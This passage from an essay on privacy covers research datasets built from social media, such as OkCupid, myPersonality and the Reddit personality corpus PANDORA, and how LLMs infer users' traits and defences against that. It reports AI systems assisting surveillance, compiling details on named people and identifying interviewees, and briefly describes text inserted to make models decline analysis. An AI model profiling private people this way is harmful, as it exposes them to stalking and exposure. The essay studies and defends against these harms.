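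Zimmer (2010) recounts in *But the data is already public* how he identified the college within days, without opening the data. The codebook showed that it was private and co-educational, with 1,640 students in the class, and the team had said elsewhere that it was in New England. A class that size suggested 5,000 to 7,500 undergraduates, and a college search site listed seven matches, though Zimmer also gives the number as 13. The codebook listed subjects such as Organismic and Evolutionary Biology, and only Harvard offered that set. In a recorded talk, Kaufman had also described the unusual way students chose their housemates, which matched Harvard's system.

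The college's name mattered because the codebook counted students by home state and nationality. It listed one student each from Montana, Wyoming, three other states and several countries, including Nepal and Albania. Someone who knew which Harvard student came from Montana could have found that student's row and read about their politics and sexual interests. Zimmer did not try to identify anybody, but Parry's newspaper quickly found one of the three students from Utah through a Facebook group. The student wasn't worried about her own data, since she posted nothing she would hide from an employer or her grandmother, but she thought the researchers should have told the class.

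Kaufman replied that the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't already on Facebook, and compared the team to someone taking notes in a public square. Zimmer answered that a person in a square sees whoever passes, while the team had a list of every student and followed them all for four years. Some of the profiles were probably not public either, because the team apparently had Harvard students download them, and those students could see profiles open only to the Harvard network. Kaufman's stronger point was that no student seemed to have suffered any harm. Zimmer argued that taking people's information out of the setting they chose is an affront to their dignity even if no harm follows.

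The team stopped approving requests less than two weeks after the release. It twice announced that sharing would resume, but by 2011 it had not. More than 200 researchers had asked for the data in the meantime. Fewer than 20 had obtained it, and each presumably kept a copy. The application process therefore protected the students better than the anonymisation did.

The team also replaced states with regions and subjects with broad fields in the codebook. The student from Montana would now be one of at least five from the "mountain" region, along with one from Wyoming and three from Utah. But if only one student from that region were a man studying humanities, he would still be easy to find.

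### Dating profiles, donated profiles and posts for AI

In 2016 Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish graduate student, and Julius Daugbjerg Bjerrekær published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. The file included their usernames, ages, locations, personality traits, the kind of relationship or sex they wanted, and their answers to thousands of questions. When asked whether the team had tried to anonymise the file, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." The accompanying paper argued that the release only put the data in a more useful form. Zimmer attacked this defence in Wired's *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science*.

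The release was dangerous because it put the data in a more useful form. A colleague who recognised a username from a gaming site could look it up in the file, and a blackmailer could sort 70,000 people by city and sexual preference. Neither would have needed an OkCupid account. The Open Science Framework, the research repository that hosted the file, removed it after OkCupid complained that it infringed copyright.

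The Facebook app myPersonality was a much more careful project, but it still failed to control access to its data. Its users had chosen to donate their data. According to a notice that Vertes (2014) posted, the team removed names and other identifiers, and other researchers had to register as collaborators to get access. More than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions eventually registered. In May 2018, *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password had been online for about four years and that a web search could find them in under a minute. A lecturer had given them to students for a course project, and they had ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub.

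The exposed data covered about three million people and included the exact wording of status updates by about 150,000 of them, which a stranger could have searched for. Nobody has shown that anyone misused the password, but a person who did would have had little reason to disclose it. The team had stopped sharing the data a month earlier, when Facebook suspended the app after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Facebook banned the app that August. The donors had agreed to let researchers see their data, so the leak broke a promise to them. People in a scraped dataset receive no such promise.

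In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI company Hugging Face, uploaded a million public posts from the social network Bluesky to the company's site, with identifiers for the accounts that wrote them. He wanted to help people build tools for the network. Bluesky users objected angrily, and he removed the file within about a day and apologised for collecting the posts without consent. The protest did not stop other people from uploading bigger collections, one of them with nearly 300 million posts.

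The argument arose again in May 2025, when researchers in Brazil published about two billion messages from more than 3,000 public servers on the chat service Discord. They had replaced usernames with codes, but each person's messages still shared a code, and an LLM could still read the text.

### Does withdrawing a dataset work?

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), by Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The creators of two of the datasets had withdrawn them in 2019. These were Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which contained millions of photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance footage from Duke University's campus. Both remained available through file-sharing sites and in datasets derived from them, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published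 months after the withdrawal.

Those datasets were standard tests for face and person recognition, so researchers had a strong reason to keep using them. A personality dataset is in less demand, and its copies may disappear sooner. Withdrawal still reduces casual access, because someone who is only curious may not look beyond the official page. But a team deciding whether to release a file should assume that release is permanent.

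### PANDORA's copies

The Zagreb team gives PANDORA to people who request it and accept a user agreement intended to protect Reddit users' privacy. Copies also circulate elsewhere. In March 2025, Hugging Face hosted *pandora-big5*, a copy with between one and ten million rows by a user called jingjietan. Its licence let anyone reuse and redistribute it, and the page showed no request form. Habib (2024) published *Automated Personality Prediction* on the repository Mendeley Data, with the Big Five scores of 1,608 users, the same number as in PANDORA, and more than 27,000 of their comments.

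The Zagreb team may have approved these copies, but people can download the Hugging Face copy without accepting the team's agreement. If mossyledger found out about PANDORA and asked the team to remove her, it would do so, as it has promised. But her neuroticism score could remain in both copies, and nobody would have to tell her that they exist. Removing her comments also wouldn't change models that other people have already trained. One is probably KM0926's *bigfivepredictions_pandora*, whose name suggests that it was trained on PANDORA to predict Big Five scores.

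Much of the reuse is close to what the team intended. *Big Five Personality Trait Prediction Based on User Comments* (2025), for example, tests whether more data improves predictions. The November 2026 study by Chakraborty and colleagues is further from the original purpose because it examines whether AI agents can improve online discussions.

PANDORA stores comments by user and doesn't preserve whole conversations. The team therefore chose 600 posts at random and collected their full threads from Reddit, a total of 108,014 comments. Many of these were probably by people who had never displayed a personality type and so were not in PANDORA. Some came from subreddits about relationships and ADHD. Going back to Reddit had one advantage for users, because Reddit no longer supplies the text of comments their authors have deleted, while an old file keeps it.

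The team then sorted PANDORA users into 17 writing styles and combined these with two genders and two age groups to make 68 invented personas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each persona, with instructions that included five real comments in the same style. One of the styles was emotional venting. The people who wrote the venting comments presumably wanted sympathy from strangers on Reddit, but the team used their words as style examples for a language model.

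The results may be useful. In an experiment with 221 students, 63% of those in all-human discussions got no reply, compared with 21% when agents with personas took part. The students knew from the consent form that AI agents might be present, whereas the Reddit users knew nothing about the study. An ethics board could reasonably approve the study, since it names nobody and the comments were public, but a user who set a flair in 2016 probably could not have expected it.

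Releasing a dataset also passes on the errors in its labels. Most PANDORA users had not stated their gender, so Chakraborty's team used predicted gender for everyone. By those predictions, women wrote 3% of the comments about technology. The Zagreb team had found that its classifier tended to misclassify women with a "thinking" personality type as men. If the predictions came from that classifier, women's true share could be higher.

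### Forms of access

| Form | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post IDs only | Readers getting posts that users have deleted | IDs and labels still point to accounts | The dataset shrinks over time |
| Altered quotations | Finding an account with an exact search | A distinctive story may still identify someone | Nobody can check the wording |
| Gated access | Casual downloading | An approved user leaks a copy | Staff time, and critics may be refused |
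| Secure analysis without download | Most copying | Results can reveal individuals | Servers, staff and slower work |
| Aggregates | Reading one person's row | Small groups can reveal a member's score | Few new analyses are possible |
| Synthetic profiles | Exposing real users | Invented text may copy real text | Weak evidence about real people |
| No release | All authorised outside access | Theft or misuse by the original team | Nobody can check the work |

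Publishing only post IDs, as the TwiSty team did for its tweets, respects users' decisions to delete their posts, but it works badly for replication because a second team can retrieve only the posts that remain. It also makes the dataset dependent on the platform, and when Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, a list of tweet IDs became almost useless to anyone who couldn't pay for access.

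Altering quotations suits papers that quote a few people. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) studied comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and quoted some in English translation, lightly paraphrased. The researchers kept no usernames, inferred no demographic traits and will not release the original comments, although these are public. A personality dataset can't easily follow this example, because a classifier learns from people's exact words and would learn the paraphraser's wording instead.

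Gated access works best when participants have agreed to it and an independent body decides who gets the data. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) describes a project whose participants explicitly agreed to share their Google search histories for science. The researchers removed web addresses and exact times, and plan to share the data through the archive GESIS, which would allow only the uses that participants accepted. They also describe a shared task in which registered teams would measure how identifiable the participants are.

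Restricting a dataset to approved teams protects it less as the number of teams grows. Suppose each team has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy. If 20 teams hold copies for five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 100 teams, it is more than 99%. The 1% is a guess, but myPersonality had over 280 registered users, and one lecturer's carelessness exposed its data.

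Researchers also need separate permission for participation and for publication. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) presents records from laboratory games about risk. Before releasing them, the team preparing the dataset checked what participants had accepted and found no explicit consent to open publication. The original researchers had also called the study anonymous, although their files contained nicknames. The team removed the nicknames, schools, exact ages and exact times, left out five people under 18, and published the rest openly. Open release is easier to defend for these records than for online comments, because few people could recognise a colleague from her choices between bets.

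With secure analysis, the data stay on one set of computers. Researchers log in or send their code, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2011, Facebook's head of data science said that the company would by then have required a project like Harvard's to run this way on Facebook's own servers. This would have prevented uncontrolled copies of the data, but a platform that owns the servers also decides who may study the platform.

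Aggregates are safer still, provided that the groups are large. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) is a study of Wikipedia's administrators, the volunteers who can block users and delete pages. The researchers share only the code that calculates totals. They withhold the code that gathers the logs of administrators' actions because, although the logs are public, making them easier to obtain in bulk could put administrators at risk. They also left the smallest language editions out of their interviews and surveys, since readers could have guessed who said what.

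Averages can reveal one person's score through subtraction. Suppose the 20 regulars of a forum average 60 out of 100 on neuroticism. Mossyledger leaves, and the remaining 19 average 58. Her score must be (20 × 60) − (19 × 58) = 98. Researchers can prevent this by adding random noise to each average, a technique called differential privacy. If the noise typically shifts an average of 20 people by 5 points, the subtraction multiplies the error by about 20 and the calculated score is worthless. For a group of 1,000, noise of about 0.1 points gives each member the same protection. The technique therefore has almost no effect on the accuracy of large studies but makes results for small groups nearly useless.

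Synthetic profiles avoid the problem of consent if the people in them don't exist. To make SynthPAI, researchers gave LLM agents invented ages, jobs and home cities and had them write about 7,800 Reddit-style comments from 300 profiles. The comments are good for testing whether an LLM can spot clues about age or city. They can't show how introverts write, because an LLM made up the link between the trait and the words.

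Chakraborty and colleagues compared synthetic discussions with real ones. Comments within a thread resembled each other more when AI personas wrote them (a similarity score of 0.458) than when humans did (0.225). The AI comments were also much less toxic, so a moderation tool's training data would include few of the insults it is meant to catch if it were trained on them. Some synthetic data may also contain real text, since an LLM given five real comments as examples could repeat parts of them.

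### What to do about PANDORA

The Zagreb team can't undo the public copies of PANDORA, but closing the main file would still help. The copies appear to cover the Big Five users, who are only 1,608 of the 10,288 people in the dataset. The other users' personality types, along with ages and locations, may be available only from the team.

Most people who want PANDORA could manage without a copy. Someone checking a published result needs the code rerun, which the team or an archive could do for them. A company testing its software for bias could send in its classifier and get back the error rates. About 3,084 users have a gender label. If half were women and the true error rate were about 10%, the team could estimate it for each gender to within about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect the gap of about six points that the team originally found. But only 430 users have a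 gender, an age and Big Five scores, so splitting them into 12 groups would leave about 36 in each. Error rates for groups that small would be too imprecise to use, and publishing them would reveal too much about the people in each group.

Chakraborty's team could also have done most of its work this way. It needed average measures of writing style, which the archive could have calculated, and a list of posts to collect from Reddit. The team would have had to write its own example comments, though.

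The team should therefore stop sending out the full file and move it to an independent archive that runs other people's code on it for free. Before the move, it should remove anyone with a stated age under 18, delete comments that no longer exist on Reddit, replace cities with countries, and remove comments from small support groups. It should message the accounts it can still reach and explain how to leave the dataset. It should also ask Hugging Face and Mendeley to remove any copies it did not approve, though some will probably survive.

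This plan requires funding for the archive, slows exploratory work, and gives researchers who already hold a copy an advantage over newcomers. The team could reduce that advantage by asking users for permission when it messages them. If 1,000 users agreed to let approved researchers download their comments and scores, the archive could offer that smaller file under a contract. It would be less representative than PANDORA, but everyone in it would know they were included.

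## What users, platforms and AI developers can do to limit inference

Even if the Zagreb team stopped sharing PANDORA, mossyledger's comments would still be on Reddit, where any stranger can copy them into a chatbot. She could change what she posts, Reddit could change what it shows, and AI companies could change which requests their assistants fulfil.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Slowkettle follows the usual advice to leave out names, places and dates, but her remarks about the subway and the exams still reveal personal information about her.

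Software that finds and masks explicit identifiers has the same weakness. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tested Microsoft's masking service on two sets of Reddit-style comments. Masking cut an LLM's accuracy on eight traits from 65.0% to 41.1% in the first set and from 60.7% to 49.9% in the second. It worked well for location, where accuracy in the first set fell from 59% to 10%, probably because people often name places. Accuracy on gender fell only from 89% to 79%, since remarks can reveal a writer's gender without containing any explicit identifier.

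### Whether people can spot the clues

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short invented comments each. Every comment revealed one of eight traits, and participants had to say which traits an LLM could infer. They spotted the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. Most noticed when a comment revealed the writer's location (67%), but few noticed when it revealed an occupation (21%). People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

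The researchers then told participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped an LLM from inferring the trait. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details, succeeded with at most 24%, even counting only the comments in which it found something to replace.

Many rewrites failed because they reworded the revealing detail instead of removing it. One comment mentioned "driving them around", which pointed to a taxi driver, and a participant changed it to giving people rides. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz. It called the building "a famous palace" but still mentioned the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the LLM still guessed Munich. The LLM did not identify the city when a participant wrote about a "local ghost story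 spot" and an executed man.

In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common method and worked 37% of the time. Replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time, and making the statement ambiguous worked 71% of the time. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures help compare the methods but overstate how often each one works.

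Real users have a harder task in one way, because nobody tells them which trait a comment reveals. But they might make more effort than participants who were editing a stranger's invented comments.

### Rewriting with an LLM

Staab and colleagues developed a method in which one LLM infers what it can about the writer of a comment, as an attacker would, and another rewrites the comment to remove the clues. These steps repeat until the first LLM can infer nothing more or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

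Such a loop might turn slowkettle's subway comment into "I fell asleep on the way to work and missed my stop." Nobody could infer Glasgow from that version, but it loses the joke, which depended on the subway line being a circle.

Shen and colleagues tried to lose less. Their tool first works out what the writer wants to achieve. Someone asking for advice about a pregnancy has to mention the pregnancy but not her city, so the tool keeps the one and removes the other. The results show the trade-off:

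| Version of the comments | Traits inferred, first set | Traits inferred, second set | Text quality (1 = original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0% | 60.7% | 1.00 |
| Identifiers masked | 41.1% | 49.9% | 0.83 and 0.81 |
| Attack-and-rewrite loop | 36.5% | 33.4% | 0.79 and 0.72 |
| Tool by Shen and colleagues | 35.3% | 41.0% | 0.92 and 0.92 |

Their tool kept much more of the text than the loop did, but it hid less in the second set. The quality score is also higher when a tool reuses the original wording, which favours light editing.

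Yan and colleagues improved the loop by giving the rewriter the attacker's step-by-step reasoning and the words that most influenced its inference. GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits from real Reddit comments fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, compared with 41.4% after the older loop. The percentages are all multiples of one seventieth, so the test probably covered only 70 traits. An LLM judge scored the new rewrites of invented comments 81 to 87 out of 100 for meaning, readability and faithfulness, compared with 88 to 92 for the older loop. In one test comment, "a bloke in Montreal" said he had loved James Bond as a teenager. The LLM took the writer of the rewritten comment for a woman, but the rewrite no longer mentioned Bond.

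The same team also tried adding text to a post that makes an LLM decline to analyse it. This cut the accuracy of several free models to below 7%, but an attacker who cleaned the text first recovered much of the lost accuracy. The method also requires access to a model's inner workings and does not stop human readers from making inferences.

Most rewriting tools require users to send the private text they want to hide to an AI company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, instead trained a small model that runs on the user's own device, at about 1% of the cost of using GPT-4o. They rewarded it for producing text from which a built-in attacker could infer little. When they penalised only correct guesses, the model learned to reword a clue just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still recover the detail. The model deleted the clue only when they penalised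 every confident guess, right or wrong. Similarly, a user who checks her posts against only one chatbot could leave in details that a stronger model would recover.

Rewriting can also protect people in released data. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 interviews about AI use that Anthropic had published and that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. Agents with web search identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model, after software had masked the names, and 10 to 12 after the attack-and-rewrite loop. The team's own tool, which uses a search agent to find details that could identify someone and replaces them with vaguer wording, reduced the number to between 0 and 7 and kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher would want. Models stronger than the three used as attackers were available by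 late 2026 and might identify more.

### Many posts, one writer

These figures mostly describe single texts, while slowkettle has a whole account. Suppose a tool hides her city in 90% of the comments that reveal it. If she writes 20 such comments, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one still reveals her city is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) similarly reports that even when posts were rewritten well, an account became easier to link to its writer as the number of posts grew. Choosing the rewrites for a group of posts together worked better than treating each post separately.

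Writing style can also link a person's accounts. In *I Am No One* (2026), an LLM profiled a writer's style from five samples and used the profile to guide its rewriting. The F1 score for matching texts to their authors fell from 66.5 to 26.0, compared with 53.1 for ordinary paraphrasing. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee lowered the score to 7.1 but produced barely readable text. Some users might not want to lose the turns of phrase that their friends on a forum recognise.

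Users can plant false clues instead of hiding true ones. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka's team, whose agent wrote dossiers on volunteers, tried this with one of them. The team thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent's dossier described the person as deliberately using mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use 5% more of its budget.

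Results from one volunteer can't settle how well decoys work. They may work better for a pseudonymous account that reveals little, because an investigator has fewer facts to check them against. But decoys also mislead friends and colleagues, and a false home town could point a careless investigator towards an innocent stranger. The agent could also use traces other than posts, such as the time zones recorded with software contributions, which Paleka and colleagues list among its methods.

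### What platforms can limit

In 2023, Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data, and Twitter, now X, ended free access. Restrictions like these make it harder to copy a whole site. Suppose a site allows each visitor 1,000 pages an hour, and an average account fills 17 pages. Copying ten million accounts would take one visitor about 19 years, but copying one account would take about a minute. The limit would slow a data broker, though the broker could still spread the work over many computers. It would hardly affect a former partner looking into one person.

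There is no way to count the profiles that such limits have prevented, but bulk data remains available to some. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) used more than 2 billion posts from 8 million subreddits, written between 2021 and 2025, with usernames and times. The data came from an existing crawl that followed Reddit's rules. The crawl could not reliably collect comments, where people in PANDORA revealed most about themselves, so the limits on crawling may have protected users somewhat. The case also shows that access now depends largely on having a suitable crawl.

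The harm to research is easier to see. Reuters reported that in a 2023 survey by a coalition of researchers, scholars described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or changed. Many concerned false information and hate speech. Charging for access also favors the wrong people, because an advertiser can pay more easily than a doctoral student. Limiting access to approved researchers would be a better filter, and EU law already requires the largest platforms to give them some access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

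Platforms can also protect users from individual strangers. Since 2025, Reddit has let people hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile page. If mossyledger hid hers, a curious runner could no longer read about her bad winter by clicking on her username. Her comments would still be in their original threads and might turn up in a search engine or an old archive. Hidden histories also make it harder for forum members to check whether a new user is a scammer.

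Making posts expire goes further. Slowkettle left her three comments over a year, so if each vanished after 90 days, a stranger might never see the ones about the subway and the exams together. The exam comment alone would still suggest her age, and anyone who copied the site every month would have all three. Expiry would also delete the answers that make old threads worth reading. Letting each user choose whether their posts expire, perhaps separately for each community, would delete fewer of those answers than a rule for everyone.

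### What assistants agree to do

The large AI companies prohibit some profiling. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people from profiling others' private or sensitive information without authorisation. Anthropic's policy barred tracking someone's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and Google's barred tracking or monitoring people without consent. Whether any of these policies prohibited guessing a commenter's age from her public posts was arguable.

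AI assistants often help with surveillance and profiling anyway. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance, and it gave substantive help with 33 (60%). The requests ranged from camera networks to profiling individuals and were not a representative sample, so this rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps stalkers. When Chen and colleagues asked one platform's AI to summarise a named person from public sources, it returned the person's nationality, career, associates and partial contact details. None of the models that Li and colleagues used as attackers refused to identify an interviewee.

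Requests to infer personal traits are hardest to refuse when they look harmless. Yan and colleagues point out that asking an LLM to guess a writer's age doesn't resemble asking for a weapon, and models have no general reason to decline. For example, a moderator may need to know whether a new member is a child. A long search that ends in a home address and a list of relatives is easier to recognise as harmful, and a company can see its agent carrying it out.

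After reading their own dossiers, 42% of the volunteers in Paleka's study thought assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. The other 44% chose neither answer, which is sensible because the same search has good uses. A journalist may be tracing the owner of a shell company, a small investor may be checking whether a founder has a record of fraud, and mossyledger may want to see what a stranger could learn about her.

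An assistant usually can't tell people with legitimate reasons to investigate someone from a stalker, who can also claim to be a journalist. But if it refuses, a newspaper can do the work by hand or use a specialist service that checks its customers, while a jealous former partner is more likely to give up. It therefore makes sense for assistants to decline by default to compile dossiers on private individuals, while still answering questions about what ministers and company directors do in those roles. For self-checks, a company could ask users to prove that they control the accounts they want to investigate, although this would not stop a controlling partner who knows their passwords.

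Refusals by a few companies won't stop well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes signs that Chinese law enforcement went ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff and AI models running on local computers. Someone who only wants to guess slowkettle's city could also use a free model. Refusals mainly deter people with little skill or patience, but that is a large group that includes most jealous former partners. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigation before release, as they do for hacking. The team didn't publish its own agent.

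### Who should carry the burden

Users can take simple precautions, such as keeping separate accounts for a support group and a running club. But most can't tell which remarks reveal their traits, and three-quarters of their rewrites fail to hide a trait even when a researcher points it out. This weakens the argument for leaving the burden with users, which is that they choose what to post and that restrictions on platforms and assistants also obstruct people who mean no harm.

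Even careful users' privacy also depends on what other people post. Antipov reports that some of the surprising findings in the dossiers came from material that volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had left online. One dossier mentioned a relative who had been in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had agreed to the investigation, but nothing suggests that the relative had.

AI companies should do more than users to limit inference, because one change to an assistant protects people who have never heard of attribute inference, including those whom others write about. Platforms should also do more than users, since they decide what is public by default. Reddit, for example, could offer a checker that runs on a user's device and warns her before she posts that her comment suggests she lives in Glasgow, so that she can decide whether to post it. Only law and politics can restrain a government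 that has its own models, since neither measure would affect it.

Mossyledger's sister could still post a photograph with a caption that congratulates mossyledger on her new teaching job and includes her full name and the school. No rewriting tool on mossyledger's phone would catch it. The platform could ask the sister whether mossyledger minds, and give mossyledger a simple way to have her name removed.
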